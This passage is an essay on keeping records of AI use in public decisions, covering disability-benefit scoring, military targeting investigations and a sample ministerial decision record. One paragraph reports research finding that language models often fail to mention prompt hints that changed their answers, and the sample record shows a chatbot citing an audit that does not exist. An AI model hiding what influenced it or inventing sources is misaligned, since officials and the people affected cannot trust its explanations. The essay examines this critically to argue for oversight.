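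An agency that lacks a record of its reasons can now use AI to generate some. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) examines how this might happen with American disability benefits. Delays in the benefits system are a good argument for automation. Of about a million applicants in one year, 36% were approved at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were entitled to.

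Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a program that scores each claim by its wording and approves anyone who reaches 100 points. It might subtract 50 points for the word "walks", but only 25 if the applicant needs a walker and can manage just 300 feet. A person could follow rules like these. But after training on a huge number of past cases, the program might subtract 20 points in one set of circumstances and 30 in another, with further exceptions inside each, and no official could explain the total in ordinary language. The agency might then have a chatbot, trained on past decisions, write a polished opinion to go with the score.

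They argue that such an opinion would be a misleading rationale, written to fit a result reached another way. They argue this partly because they think language models only predict the next word and can't reason about law, a view that was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. The objection doesn't depend on that view. Even a brilliant lawyer who saw only the file and the total couldn't say why the program gave an applicant 96 points. She could say why a sensible official *might* have refused the claim, but the applicant would then be appealing against a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

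The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed accepting AI-written opinions if they are as good as those of human judges. On that view, an opinion should be judged by whether its reasons justify the result. Judges may also reach a conclusion first and find the reasons later. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that a judge who writes her own opinion may change her mind while writing it, and that she loses this chance if a chatbot argues for her first impression. They would let the scoring program grant obviously strong claims quickly, without written reasons, but never refuse any.

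When the same model makes a recommendation and explains it, the explanation may leave out something that influenced the recommendation. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In *Did the Model Use That?*, two much newer models acknowledged such an influence even less often. The studies used different tests, so they don't show that models now disclose less, but the newer results give no sign that the problem has gone away.

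If a caseworker's prompt mentions that the applicant has complained before, the model might recommend refusal partly for that reason but cite only the medical evidence. Someone with the full prompt can check for this by running it several times with and without the remark about complaints and comparing the recommendations, which isn't possible with only the model's explanation. An agency should therefore keep the full input and file the model's explanation as another AI output.

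### What a military investigator needs

Armed forces face the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* divides an investigation into collecting evidence and assessing it. Investigators must determine whether a wrongful strike came from malice, a technical fault or a wider problem that will cause more deaths. The laws of war require states to suppress violations but don't specify what evidence to collect, so each state largely decides for itself.

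To reconstruct an AI recommendation, an investigator would need to know what went into the system, what came out, and what the analyst saw. The inputs include the images, the intercepts, and the target database entries as they stood on the day of the recommendation, with the date each entry was last checked. For the output, the investigator would need the label, the confidence figure, the threshold and the exact version of the model. Other necessary details are how long the analyst had the file open, what else was on the screen, and whether anyone had objected. Records of rejected recommendations are also needed because they help show whether the analyst ever rejected the system's advice.

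Updating a model can destroy this evidence, even if nobody intends it. Suppose software labelled a building a weapons store in March with a confidence of 0.81. The supplier updates the model in April, and in June an investigator runs the same image and gets 0.44. She can't tell whether the March version was overconfident or the analyst has misremembered the figure. If the supplier has deleted the March version, she can find out only if the army saved the original output. Rerunning a language model is even less reliable, because the same version can give different answers to the same prompt.

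Secrecy is the other obstacle. An army has good reasons not to publish what its sensors can detect, and a supplier may claim that its model is a trade secret. But secrecy doesn't explain every gap. If the US military truly couldn't tell whether computer vision had helped find the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, it couldn't have answered the question even for investigators cleared to see secret material. A field in each strike file naming the software used would have let it answer.

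An army could make tampering with its logs detectable without revealing its secrets. A standard program can compute a short code, called a *hash*, from any file, and the code changes if anyone alters even one character. If the army gave the hash of each day's logs to an outside body such as a court or an inspector general, that body would learn nothing about the targets. Years later, investigators with security clearance could use the hash to check that the logs they received had not been altered. The method can't reveal events that the system never logged.

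AI may also make some investigations easier. The Just Security article points out that digital systems can automatically log the moments before an attack, whereas a conversation between two analysts may leave no trace. An army that replaced phone calls with a single digital platform could end up with a much better record, if it kept the record and let someone independent read it.

### A decision record, filled in

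The minister's file on the Rivers Inspectorate contained only the signed order. The table shows what the file might have contained if she had used the ministry's official chatbot account and kept a proper record. Every detail is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the environment agency already do everything the Rivers Inspectorate does? Before asking, the minister favoured closure and had told a colleague so on 3 March. |
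| Prompts and outputs | Two prompts on 4 April, at 19:12 and 19:31, attached in full with both answers. No others. The first asked how far the duties overlap. The answer said about 70% and cited a 2021 audit. The second asked which duties only the inspectorate performs. The answer listed emergency inspections after floods. |
| Model version | The ministry's licensed chatbot, release of 10 March, with web search on. |
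| Date of the data | Both bodies' lists of duties, current to 31 January, attached to each prompt. Web search on 4 April. |
| Checks made | The audit office confirmed by phone that the 2021 audit does not exist. An official compared the lists by hand and found that 11 of the inspectorate's 18 duties overlap (61%). |
| Contrary evidence | Seven duties would lapse, including inspections after floods. The inspectorate's chief engineer says the agency has only two dam engineers. |
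| Deciding person | The minister, on 22 April. |
| Reasons | "Closure would save £1.1 million a year but leave nobody to inspect dams after a flood. I will move the 11 shared duties to the agency and keep a smaller inspectorate for the other seven. I have not relied on the 70% figure or the audit." |

A member of parliament who read this could see that the chatbot's figure played no part in the final reasons, but that its second answer pointed towards a real problem. She could also ring the chief engineer. The words "No others" matter because without them a minister could ask five times and file only the answer she liked.

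The most useful entry may be the minister's admission that she already favoured closure, though she is unlikely to volunteer it. She should write it down before she opens the chatbot, because afterwards she could easily misremember having had an open mind. Software can save the prompts, times and model version automatically, which gives her less work and less opportunity to alter the record. A person has to write the reasons, but if a chatbot drafts them, the file should include that prompt too.

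A minister could still cheat by trying out prompts on her own phone first. But if she then signs "No others", she has made a specific false statement, which is riskier than leaving something out of the record, as the corruption findings against two Robodebt officials illustrate.

### Cost, privacy and frank advice

Nobody could keep such a record for every use of AI. If each of Redbox's 30,000 weekly messages needed 15 minutes of paperwork, the work would take 7,500 hours a week, or 200 people working full time. If only one message in 100 contributed to a decision, and only those needed a record, it would take 75 hours, or two people. The civil service would have to decide which messages count, and some officials would presumably define a decision as narrowly as they could. A sensible definition might include anything that affects a person's rights, closes a public body, makes a rule or leads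 to the use of force.

Saving the chats automatically is much cheaper, since text takes up very little space. Searching them takes more work, especially when nobody has filed them. DSIT could have searched more chats within its 24-hour limit if each had been saved with the decision it concerned, as the ICO recommends for official material generally.

Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. A caseworker's prompts may contain a stranger's medical history, and a targeting log may contain the phone records of people who turned out to have no connection to any armed group. The risk of a leak or misuse grows the longer an agency keeps this material. But deleting it early can also hurt the people it describes, because a woman who lost her benefits may need the prompt to prove why. Agencies could keep the file until the time for appeals has passed, restrict who can open it, and remove names before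 releasing anything. Separate work accounts would also protect officials, since nobody would have to search their private chats for work-related ones.

The hardest objection is that officials will stop thinking aloud. A good minister might ask a chatbot for the best case against her own policy, or for the meaning of a word she is ashamed not to know. If her opponents can read those prompts a month later, she may stop asking or use her own phone instead. Kyle's chats made headlines, and the department of his successor, Kendall, reported that she had none. That may just reflect how she prefers to work, but other ministers could easily have become more guarded after seeing what happened to him.

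Public bodies can keep a record without publishing it at once. British law already lets them withhold some advice and policy discussions where disclosure would do more harm than good. They could also withhold exploratory prompts but let courts, auditors and ombudsmen see them in confidence if a decision went wrong. Prompts that produced a figure or reason the government has used in public deserve less protection, because it has already asked people to rely on the result.

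Some chilling would be welcome, because an official who knows somebody may read his prompts might hesitate before asking a chatbot to make a letter sound as if the city hadn't broken the law. He might also word the prompt more carefully. Spell handed over nearly three years of chats and was written about in two languages, while the governments that refused Hsieh's requests didn't get that attention. Other city managers have little reason to follow Spell's example unless the duty to keep and disclose these records applies to everyone.
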